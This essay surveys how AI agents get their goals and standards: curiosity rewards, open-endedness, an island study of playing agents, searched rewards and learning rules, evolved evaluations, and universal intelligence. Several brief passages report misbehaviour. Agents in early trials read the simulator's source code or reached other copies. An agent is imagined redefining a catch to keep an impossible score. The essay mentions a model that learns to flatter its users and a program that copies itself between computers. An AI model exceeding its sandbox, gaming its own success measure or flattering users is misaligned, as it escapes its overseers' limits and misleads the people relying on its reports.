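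Curiosity works less well when an agent can keep triggering random events. The researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. If there were 100 equally likely channels, even a perfect model could give each only a 1% chance, so every change of channel would earn a curiosity reward of 4.6, no matter how often the agent repeated it. The agents also got a reward for reaching a particular room. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some runs eventually reached the room consistently.

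As with reward hacking, an agent that stays in front of the television fails only by a standard other than its reward. One such standard is whether it reaches the room, a goal the researchers chose. Another is whether its predictions are still improving, which does not depend on any goal in the maze. The usual remedy is to reward improvement in predictions instead of surprise, which is close to what the program-writing network in Cowsik and colleagues' experiment did.

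### Open-endedness and its observer

Open-endedness is the capacity to keep producing new and interesting things indefinitely, and one definition of it includes both surprise and improvement. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if that observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products might be aircraft designs, scientific papers or successive versions of a Go program.

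The observer tries to predict the products. Write ℓ(t, T) for its average error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is novel if, however much the observer has seen, there is always a later product that it would predict less well:

for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

It is learnable if seeing more products always makes a later one easier to predict:

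for all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

A student reading the papers of a research laboratory might make errors like these (the numbers are invented):

| Papers read so far | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The errors rise along each row, so the later papers are more surprising, but they fall down each column, so reading helps the student predict the papers. If both patterns continued forever, the laboratory would be open-ended for this student. A television showing random noise would not be, because once the student has learned that it is noise, there is nothing more to discover. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise would stay surprising, but it would not be open-ended either, because earlier channels do not help the student predict the next.

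Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them, but an engineering student finds them new and can learn from them. The researchers apply the same reasoning to self-play in Go. The successive versions of the program are open-ended for a strong player, because they keep producing unexpected moves that the player can learn from. They are not open-ended for an average player, who eventually cannot follow the moves, or for an oracle that already knows perfect play and would find nothing new in them.

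If the observer is a person, a system can stop being open-ended without changing, because people can no longer keep up with what it produces. Those products might still be novel and learnable to the machine itself long afterwards, if its memory is better than ours. Hughes and colleagues call humans the pre-eminent observers because they want AI to produce things of value to people, and because people cannot oversee what they do not understand. AI that people use therefore needs a human observer, although a system could in principle be open-ended to another kind of observer.

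The definition accepts any observer that can make predictions and measure its errors, so the observer could be a program. It could also be the system itself, as when AlphaGo trained against its own play. But someone or something still has to choose which errors count. A research student, for example, attends to a paper's method and ignores its font. Hughes and colleagues define "interestingness" entirely by this choice. They require the observer to fix it before seeing the system, because otherwise an observer could find almost anything open-ended.

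They also suggest that all reasonable observers might agree if each approximated an ideal method of prediction known as Solomonoff induction, which considers every explanation a computer could run and favours the simplest. Ideal predictors would agree on how predictable something is, but two of them could still disagree about an aircraft if one tried to predict the shape of its wings and the other the colour of its paint.

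A third kind of observer is a language model. It costs less than a person and can judge products all day, but it learned what is interesting from text people wrote.

### A filter for boring tasks

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model in this way to choose what an agent should practise. It was motivated by a weakness in rewarding agents for improvement. An agent rewarded this way will avoid the random television, but it could spend forever learning to lay out cutlery in slightly different arrangements, hardly any of which are worth learning.

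They tested their method in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. They picked 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They then added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They told the language model GPT-3 which tasks the agent already did well, and it predicted which others a person would find interesting. The program then multiplied the weight of every boring task by 0.001. If the agent was improving equally fast at one interesting and one boring task, it would practise the boring one about once for every thousand times it practised the interesting one.

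| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned, including boring ones | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By recent improvement | 55 | 9 |
| By recent improvement, with the language model's filter | 82 | 14 |

A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The last column is partly circular, because the researchers decided which tasks were interesting and the language model mostly agreed with them. The total is better evidence because it includes the tasks that the filter held back. The agent learned more of those too, presumably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood needs to learn little more to collect five. This worked because the boring tasks were variations on the interesting ones. If a world contained a useful skill that looked dull to people, the same filter would make the agent practise it a thousand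 times less.

A second experiment, in a simulated kitchen, had no list of tasks. GPT-4 invented tasks, such as slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent learned more tasks than agents that practised randomly generated ones. GPT-4 therefore filled two of the five human roles, setting goals and checking results. People contributed to both indirectly, through the text GPT-4 had learned from and instructions asking for "interestingly different tasks".

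The language model's idea of what is interesting also stays fixed, whatever the agent finds in the kitchen, although the model's recommendations change as the agent improves. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) criticizes a similar system, SENSEI, for fixing its notion of interestingness before exploration begins. The paper argues that agents should eventually formulate their own problems, for instance by proposing a benchmark or a measure of success, and revise them based on what they learn.

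### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, removed the reward altogether. They gave a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, a body on a small simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things, and it reads a text description of its surroundings. Thirteen copies each spent 30 hours there alone. Every hour the researchers restored the island and cleared each agent's working memory, but the agent kept the notes it had written.

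Nobody assigned the agents a goal, but they did get some direction. Each one had a file describing it as curious, easily bored and in love with exploring. Whenever it stopped, it received an automatic message to "continue doing whatever you want to do". Another file included a request to record knowledge and techniques that would help it later, which may have encouraged it to look for some. The researchers also limited where it could explore. In early trials without these limits, agents read the island's source code or found the other copies and started interacting with them.

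The agents climbed hills, stacked towers, arranged cubes into star constellations and went bowling with the rock. One lost the ring in the sea and built a heart in memory of it. Agent 12 drew a different figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat.

Describing the agents as curious does not seem to explain this variety, since five more agents without that description did a similar range of things. The underlying model mattered more. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 did much less, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their notes. Claude's training is therefore part of the explanation, and it included a great deal of human writing about games, monuments and the night sky.

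Cloos and colleagues judged whether the agents were playing by four signs of play taken from writers on human and animal behaviour. The player makes up unnecessary rules, returns to an activity in varied forms, treats objects as something else, and is willing to drop or change its goals. A language model, Claude Opus 5, read the records and scored each episode from 0 to 100 on each sign, using examples of ordinary human play as a guide. It had to ignore anything an agent only talked about doing. On each sign, agents running Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times the score of agents running Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

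This method carefully measures resemblance to play, and Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agents enjoyed themselves. But both the signs and the examples come from what people already recognise as play. If an agent spent its 30 hours on something absorbing that has no human counterpart, nothing in them would lead the judge to score it highly.

### What the agents had learned

Cloos and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned anything in the 30 hours. They gave each of the 13 agents an hour on each of four goals and compared them with 13 otherwise identical agents with empty notes. The Spire is the island's highest point.

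| Goal | Agents with 30 hours on the island | Agents with no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

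The model itself had not changed, so any improvement had to come from the notes. The researchers confirmed this by editing them. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores did not change. Another agent had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this.

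Six agents also discovered that a block thrown mid-jump keeps the speed of the jump and flies much higher. The researchers did not know about this rule, which an AI coding tool had added to the simulator unasked. When the researchers removed the rule from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes instead of one to get a block onto the Spire.

These comparisons don't use human performance, but the researchers chose the four goals. If they had tested only the tallest tower, they would have found no clear benefit from 30 hours of play. Agent 12 is the clearest example of how the choice of goals affects the results. It had written in its notes that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never stepped onto a raised platform, so it was badly prepared for any goal that required climbing. It had spent its time drawing with cubes, but nobody tested whether it had become good at that.

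Researchers could make the test depend less on their own goals by having both groups predict what would happen on the island after a given action. A program would pick the actions at random, such as throwing the ring at a certain speed from a certain spot, and the simulator would supply the answers. Agents that had learned more about the island should make smaller errors. Someone would still have to choose the mix of questions, but no one would have to decide what was worth building.

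### Tasks invented by people and by a language model

The agents on the island invented activities that people can easily recognise. *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely a model's ideas for activities resemble people's. The study asked 176 people to imagine passing the time in a room full of everyday objects. Each person invented at least three tasks, each with a goal and a way of scoring it, for a total of 575. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got the same instructions, and in one version it also got the personal values and thinking style of one of the participants.

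The model invented less physical and less social tasks than people did. When it was given the participants' profiles, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic. Only 5% involved relaxing or household activities, compared with 32% of the human tasks. When the room contained another person, 58% of the human tasks were for more than one player, such as a pillow fight, compared with 24% of the tasks from the model with profiles. People who valued openness to change invented tasks that others found more novel and more fun, but telling the model about these values did not reproduce this pattern.

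Yet 75 other people, who did not know where the tasks came from, rated the model's tasks as more novel and more fun. Lu and colleagues want agents that behave like people, so they regard the differences as a gap to close, but someone designing a party game would regard them as an advantage. The evaluation of the tasks depends on whether they are judged by their similarity to people's behaviour or by how much people enjoy them.

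The ratings have two weaknesses. The raters saw every human task but only the first one the model produced for each profile, and first ideas may differ from later ones. They also judged how fun tasks such as a pillow fight or the model's music games would be only by reading about them, which Silver and Sutton would call prejudgement. Lu and colleagues point out that training on human ratings may also favour answers that sound fun.

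### Whether a system can change its own standards

A system that invents its own activities may still judge them by a standard that someone gave it. Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, proposed three conditions for creative autonomy, which is the freedom to pursue a course that the programmer or user did not intend:

1. **Autonomous evaluation.** The system can decide how much it likes something without asking anyone else, human or machine, at the time.
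2. **Autonomous change.** It starts and guides changes to its own standards, and nobody tells it when or how to change them.
3. **Non-randomness.** Neither its judgments nor the changes to its standards are purely random.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A program with a fixed formula for beauty can judge pictures without help, but its standards will always be the ones its programmer chose.

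Jennings sketched how a program could acquire its own standards by talking to critics. A program that designs chairs, for example, might begin by copying its critics' tastes. When a critic it rates highly praises one of its chairs, it stores that chair as a success. Later the same critic attacks a very similar chair. The program has to update its record of what the critic likes, which should also lower its rating of the first chair. But its designers have built it so that it cannot accept a large fall in the value of its past successes. It can resolve the conflict by adopting a rule of its own, perhaps that curved backs are good whatever the critic thinks.

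A single critic could keep provoking such changes until the program's taste suited that critic. Jennings therefore expected autonomy to need many critics, so that none could steer the result, but acknowledged that this claim still needed testing.

| System | Judges without asking anyone | Changes its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Burda and colleagues' curious agents | Yes, from their own prediction errors | No, the formula for reward stays the same |
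| The agent in *OMNI* | Only if the language model counts as part of the system | No, the language model's taste stays the same |
| The agents on the island | Yes, for most of what they did | Possibly |

The curious agents always favor what is new to them, so their standard stays the same even though a room that earned 4.6 on the first visit soon earns 0.1. In the same way, a reader who always wants a book they have not read keeps choosing different books by the same rule.

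Two agents on the island are better candidates. Agent 1 invented a throwing and catching game and returned to it over many hours, adding new heights, timing rules and extra objects. Agent 10 concluded that it had learned to juggle two blocks and built a monument to celebrate. It then recorded 50 rounds of juggling in 2.4 seconds and noticed this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. Its program had been grabbing the blocks back just after letting go. The agent cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

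Agent 10 was arguably applying a standard it already had, since it had meant to catch falling blocks all along. Agent 1 did change what counted as success, but making a game harder after mastering it could reflect a constant preference for activities that are new and just difficult enough. To tell the difference, researchers could show an agent the same set of recorded activities at the start and after 30 hours, and ask it which were most worth doing. Repeating the question with the same notes would show how much of any change was due to chance. If deleting the notes about an experience reversed the change, that experience had altered the agent's standard. Cloos and colleagues used this method to trace skills, and it should work for preferences too.

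One could object that even a positive result would leave people in charge, because somebody built the mechanism by which the standards change. In Jennings's sketch, for example, a programmer decides how large a fall in pride the system can bear. But if being shaped by others rules out autonomy, it rules it out for people too, since they did not choose how their own tastes develop. Evolution, parents and friends had a great deal to do with it, and most of us still regard an adult's taste in music as their own.

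A more serious objection is that Jennings's conditions do not require the new standard to be any good. Suppose agent 10 had reacted to its impossible record by deciding that grabbing a block back straight away counts as a catch. It would have judged for itself, changed its standard without being told to, had a reason, and kept its score of 50. Most people would say that it had cheated. The island's physics can be used to check that the blocks barely left the agent's hands, but not that juggling requires them to fly. That requirement comes from what people mean by juggling, which the model had learned from human writing. If the agent had given the activity a new name, 50 would have been a correct score in that new game, and anyone who thought it a worse game would have needed some further standard to say why.

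## Rewards and learning rules that no person wrote

The curious agents had no task, but researchers still wrote the formula for their reward. A search program can instead find a reward by training agents on thousands of candidates and keeping the one that produces the best agents, though it needs a criterion for judging them.

### Fitness and reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish an agent's fitness from its reward. Fitness is an outside measure of the agent's whole life, while reward is the only signal the agent learns from. In animals, fitness is reproductive success, and rewards are the pleasures and pains that evolution built in. A squirrel eats because it is hungry and food tastes good, without considering how many descendants it will have.

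They define the optimal reward, r*, as the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

R is the set of candidate rewards, and h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly chosen environment. F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments.

Their main example is a 6 × 6 grid with walls that divide it into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and the corners vary between environments. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking stops its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking adds nothing.

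Singh and colleagues had a program test 3,240 rewards over agent lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each reward assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Agents did very poorly when they learned from the obvious reward, which is a positive number whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
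| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows matter most, because the agent is nearly always hungry. Drinking immediately raises its reward by 0.04, so it learns to visit the water before it has learned that drinking lets it eat. A reward that ignores thirst makes this connection much harder to learn. The food is at least five moves from the water, and the agent has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of going five steps without getting thirsty again. Even on the shortest route, it would often arrive thirsty again and unable to eat.

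Every reward that beat the best reward that ignored thirst penalized the agent for being thirsty. But the penalty had to be about the right size, since some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

The best reward depends on the learner as well as on fitness. In theory, the agent's learning method eventually finds the best policy for any reward, so an agent with unlimited time could probably have learned from fitness alone. The thirst penalty helps an agent that has to learn within one lifetime.

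In a second experiment, the food was inside boxes, and in one version it appeared only after the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalized opening a box while hungry (−0.01) less than being hungry at other times (−0.05). Agents therefore spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and had learned to open them by the time the food appeared. The search selected this reward function because it raised fitness later, although the behavior it produced looks like curiosity.

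A search set the numbers in the last column of the table, but Singh and colleagues decided that being fed counts towards fitness and that quenching thirst does not. If each step without thirst had also counted, the search would probably have produced a larger penalty.

### A learning rule found by search

Researchers can also search for the learning rule, the procedure that changes an agent's network after each experience. People normally write this rule, as with the temporal-difference formula that corrected the vacuum cleaner's estimate for the bedroom. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the rule with a second neural network, the meta-network. The meta-network takes the agent's recent outputs and rewards and produces targets for the agent's predictions and for the probability of each action. The agent's network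 then changes so that its outputs are closer to those targets. Some of the predictions have no assigned meaning, so the search can find uses for them.

Oh and colleagues searched over the meta-network's parameters, which were random at first and so produced a useless rule. Many agents learned in different games under the same rule. A program measured how well the agents performed, calculated how a small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance, and made the change. The outer objective, the quantity the search was designed to increase, was the reward the agents collected in their games.

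One such rule, Disco57, was developed on the 57 standard Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it beat earlier rules designed by people on those games, with a human-normalised score of 13.86, where the games tester scores 1. This figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. The leaderboard Codesota's *Disco57* lists the same result as 1,386, with the tester at 100, and ranks it only fifth of 12, perhaps because the other entries average their games differently.

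A rule that works only on the games used to develop it is of little use, so Oh and colleagues also tested Disco57 on unfamiliar games. They then developed a second rule, Disco103, on a wider set that added ProcGen games, which have randomly generated levels, and the 3D tasks in DMLab-30.

| Test | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Used in development; 13.86 | Used in development; similar score |
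| ProcGen | New; beat published methods | Used in development; higher score |
| Crafter | New; competitive | New; human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | New; third on a 2021 contest's leaderboard | New; higher score |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | New; lower than Disco103 | New; close to MuZero |

The results on new games are the best evidence that the search found a general way of learning. The human tester's score serves only as the unit for the Atari result, and another fixed reference would have ranked the rules in the same order on any one game.

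People still designed the agents' networks, the way an agent moves towards its targets, and the method of search. In the *Nature* commentary *AI that develops its own algorithms*, Lehman (2025) argues that these choices effectively rule out truly different conceptions of reinforcement learning, and that widening the search would require new human insights. Lehman adds that this kind of search cannot solve the problem of designing a good reward, because it takes each game's reward as given. A language model that learns to flatter its users is maximising a badly chosen reward, and a better learning rule might make it flatter them more effectively.

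The choice of outer objective also limits what researchers know about the resulting rule. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested how Disco103 uses its memory of earlier updates. In Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, the rule still worked when Luo multiplied every reward by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo repeatedly erased its memory, it worked only from 1 to 1,000. An average game score does not reveal this robustness, which is useful because multiplying the rewards does not change which outcomes are better. Luo proposes making robustness to the scale of rewards, learning over long periods and several other abilities part of the outer objective in future searches. Those searches might produce better rules, but people would have to add to what they measure.

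### Where the chain of objectives ends

Searching for a reward requires an outer objective to rank the candidates. A program could search for the outer objective too, but that search would need its own objective, and so on. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, describe the same regress in animals. An animal that learns needs something to evaluate its actions. If it learned how to evaluate them, something else must have guided that learning, so at least one evaluation system "cannot be learned".

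Adding levels of self-improvement does not remove the need for a way to determine which changes are improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) describes a 1987 design in which programs evolved better ways of evolving programs, with further levels above those. It also describes surrounding a self-modifying program with a framework that lets only "useful" changes survive. In one version, usefulness is measured by how much reward the program collects per unit of time, so the reward still determines which changes survive, even though the program can rewrite the way it learns.

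The final standard for judging a learned reward or learning rule can come from a human choice, an arbitrary choice or survival. Singh and colleagues chose food as their standard, and Oh and colleagues used scores that game designers had written. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the standard is the user's satisfaction.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried something close to an arbitrary choice. Gaspard used Oh and colleagues' method to develop a learning rule, but on games that random neural networks had generated. A game's state is a list of 32 numbers, and the agent has four actions. One random network determines how each action changes the state, another prescribes an action for every state, and a third scores the state that follows. The reward is

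r = −½ × d + ½ × f

where d is 0 if the agent takes the prescribed action and 1 if it does not, and f is the score of the next state, between −1 and 1. If that score is 0.4, the agent gets 0.2 for obeying and −0.3 for disobeying. The prescribed action has no purpose, and a different random draw might have penalised it.

Yet the rule improved on its untrained version in all 26 games that Gaspard tested, including six that people had designed. The table shows the average scores on those six, where higher is better.

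| Game | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The trained rule performed much worse than DQN, whose learning rule people wrote. Its results were also uneven, and in Space Invaders two of the five agents using it did worse than agents using the untrained rule. Gaspard also developed only one rule, with a small fraction of the experience that Oh and colleagues used. Still, the experiment shows that meaningless rewards can teach a program something about learning that carries over to other goals.

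The choice was only partly arbitrary. Gaspard wrote the formula and kept only games in which a standard learning program did better than simple strategies, such as always taking the same action. Without this filter, many games might have offered little to learn. Gaspard also needed the six human-designed games to show that the rule was useful beyond random games.

An agent in one of the random games has a definite standard of success that nobody chose for its content. Evaluators can measure the agent against its standard, but any reason to prefer that standard to its opposite has to come from outside the game.

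### Creatures that inherit their evaluations

Simulated evolution can select individuals by survival instead of by a score. *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence* (2021) distinguishes these two approaches. In evolutionary computation, a program gives each individual a fitness score and uses the scores to produce the next generation. In self-replication, individuals that meet the conditions for staying alive can copy themselves and the rest disappear, so the program doesn't need to rank them.

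The classic example of creatures that evolve their own rewards is a simulation by Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Their creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature inherits two small neural networks. The action network chooses where to move, and it learns. The evaluation network rates the creature's current situation, and it stays the same for life. The creature's reward at time t is the change in that rating:

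r_t = E_t − E_{t−1}

If the evaluation network gives 0.3 when a plant is far away and 0.5 when it is near, a step towards the plant earns a reward of 0.2, and the creature becomes more likely to repeat that step. A creature that inherits the opposite ratings learns to avoid plants and will probably starve before it reproduces. The program never scores the evaluation networks, but creatures whose networks give high ratings to things that help them survive and reproduce leave more offspring, which inherit their networks with small random changes.

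Ackley and Littman published few of their settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran it 4,000 times for each kind of creature and recorded how long each population lasted, up to 2,000 steps.

| Creatures | Average time until the population died out or the run ended |
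|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 steps |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps |
| Random networks that never change | 905 steps |
| Random movement | 864 steps |
| Evolution only | 837 steps |

Evolution added only a little to learning here and didn't help without it, probably because 2,000 steps allow few generations. Ackley and Littman ran their simulation for over three million steps and found that behaviour creatures first had to learn, such as approaching plants, could gradually become innate. They also found a "shielding" effect. Once creatures approached plants by instinct, a bad evaluation network did them little harm, so selection no longer corrected it.

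The programmers fixed many parts of the system. In the rebuilt version, a move uses 0.3 units of energy, a plant restores 100, and a carnivore's attack removes a tenth of a creature's full health. A creature needs 60 units to reproduce and uses 50 doing so. The programmers also designed the networks, the senses and the way reward changes behaviour. As Batali and Grundy point out, the evaluation network receives the creature's health and energy as inputs, and these two numbers determine which creatures die and which reproduce. A network that just rated high energy as good would do fairly well.

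Setting these conditions is different from setting the creatures' goals, because what evolves or develops under them may not be what the programmers wanted. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), agents chose when to mate and learned from a reward based on energy. As they learned, they mated less, which hindered evolution. The researchers had to add a reward for mating. If the agents had inherited their rewards, as Ackley and Littman's creatures did, selection would have favoured those that found mating rewarding.

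Later simulations leave out more of the designer's objectives. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Richard Bailey (2025) defines success as survival and avoids permanent objectives because they may not suit new conditions. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior* (2025) describes worlds of a million cells with more than 60,000 agents. The agents have no reward and change only through mutation when parents copy themselves, but people still wrote the conditions for staying alive.

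In nature, no one wrote the rewards that animals learn from. Chemistry determines how much energy a nut contains, and no one decided how much a squirrel needs to survive the winter. Evolution works without a written definition of fitness, which biologists estimate by counting offspring. The innate pleasures and pains that guide an animal's learning exist because animals with similar ones left more descendants. These rewards therefore come from the process of natural selection, and there is no further objective behind them to explain.

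### Whether survival can set a standard

This strengthens the argument from the squirrel, which runs:

1. Animals have goals, such as finding food, that no person chose.
2. An animal can succeed or fail at such a goal.
3. So human-defined goals are not necessary in principle for evaluation.

One objection to the second step is that "fail" is only an observer's description. Waves on a beach grind soft stones into sand and leave the hard ones, but the soft stones haven't failed at anything. Natural selection likewise explains why squirrels look for nuts, but it doesn't make finding them good.

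In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that living things differ from stones because of how their features came to exist. On her account, a feature's function is whatever earlier copies of it did that explains why organisms kept reproducing it. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function. Hearts also make noise, but that is not their function because it does not explain why hearts exist. A stone's hardness helps it last, but it has no function in this sense because stones have no offspring to inherit it.

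On this account, something can have a function that it fails to perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning, because pumping is still its function. Failure can even be the usual outcome. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though most never do. A function also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Hearts pumped blood long before anyone understood the circulation, and people who had other theories about the heart were wrong.

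On Millikan's account, the evaluation network in Ackley and Littman's creatures would seem to have the function of steering learning towards behaviour that kept the creatures' ancestors alive. A mutant network that rates carnivores highly would be malfunctioning, even though it determines the creature's own reward. The shielding effect complicates this, because a network that has not been under selection for a million steps may no longer have that function. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that functions depend on recent selection, which would explain how a network could lose its function.

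The main problem with Millikan's account is that it relies on history. If an exact copy of a squirrel came into existence by chance, its heart would pump just as well but would have no function, so it could not malfunction. Millikan accepts this consequence, but many people find it hard to believe.

Another approach looks at what an organism is doing now. A living cell must constantly rebuild its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, or it ceases to exist. Ezequiel Di Paolo, in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), argues that this alone gives only a crude standard, whether the organism lives or dies. For one situation to be better than another, the organism must also detect that it is heading towards its limits and act to move away from them. A bacterium does this when it runs short of sugar and swims towards more. Sugar is good for the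 bacterium because of how the bacterium keeps itself going, whatever its ancestors did.

In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke apply this approach to machines. They argue that existing artificial systems get their goals from outside because they do not produce and maintain themselves. A robot that seeks a charger when its battery is low resembles the bacterium, but its body does not fall apart when the battery runs out, and someone can recharge it a year later. Froese and Ziemke suggest that engineers would have to create conditions in which a self-maintaining system could form, instead of designing its behaviour directly.

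The two approaches therefore lead to different conclusions about the simulated creatures. Millikan's account is based on copying and selection, which the simulation has. On Froese and Ziemke's account, the creatures probably have no goals of their own, because the computer preserves each creature's networks without any effort by the creature. This continues until the creature's energy reaches zero and the program removes it. The argument depends only on the case of squirrels, where both approaches lead to the same conclusion.

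Some chess moves are mistakes because people agreed to count checkmate as winning, so a fact about people is enough to set a standard. The accounts based on selection and self-maintenance also rely on facts, about what ancestors did and what keeps a cell intact. A sceptic can still object that these facts don't seem to make anything good, but then has to explain why a fact about human agreement can set a standard and they cannot.

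The best explanation is probably that a standard requires someone who cares about the outcome. People care about winning at chess, while perhaps nothing matters to a bacterium or a heart. This is a serious reason to doubt that function or self-maintenance is enough to set a standard. But a hungry squirrel very probably cares whether it finds food, so a standard would require a mind, though not necessarily a human one. A sceptic who still claims that only people can supply standards would have to hold that nothing matters to any other animal, which is much harder to believe.

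The fact that an organism has a standard of success does not give anyone else a reason to adopt it. A tapeworm thriving in someone's gut is succeeding on both accounts, but the host should still take medicine to kill it. Similarly, a program that evolved to copy itself between computers might succeed by a standard that nobody chose, and people would still have good reason to delete it.

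## Intelligence tests designed without a human reference

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a single score for any animal or machine, which they call "in no way anthropocentric". A tapeworm and a squirrel can both thrive, but they succeed at different things, so their success doesn't show which is more capable. Legg and Hutter did not want a relative score like IQ, which only compares a person with other people. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the average machine changes with every advance in technology, so a score relative to the average would soon lose its meaning.

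### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula takes the widest range that a computer could test:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
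- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
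- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each environment comes with its own reward, so the set covers every goal that a program can express and nobody has to pick one. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter therefore halve an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. A test-taker who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

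On Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that acts at random gets a low score. So does the chess computer Deep Blue, because it can only play chess, which is one rather complex environment among infinitely many. A very simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would beat both. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that considers every computable environment before each action, would get the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly or calculate the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment, so the formula defines intelligence but can't yet be used to test it. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a person would score. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they wondered whether some learning algorithms might do nearly as well.

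### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

A reference machine is in effect a programming language. If the language has a built-in command for setting up a board, programs for board games are short, and board games get more weight. Suppose there were only two environments, a board game and a game of guessing coin tosses, and two agents with these invented results:

| | Board-game specialist | General learner |
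|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in the board game | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Expected reward in the coin game | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Score if the board game takes 2 bits and the coin game 4 | 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 = 0.238 | 0.4/4 + 0.6/16 = 0.138 |
| Score if the board game takes 4 bits and the coin game 2 | 0.9/16 + 0.2/4 = 0.106 | 0.4/16 + 0.6/4 = 0.175 |

The specialist wins on the first machine and the learner wins on the second, although neither agent has changed.

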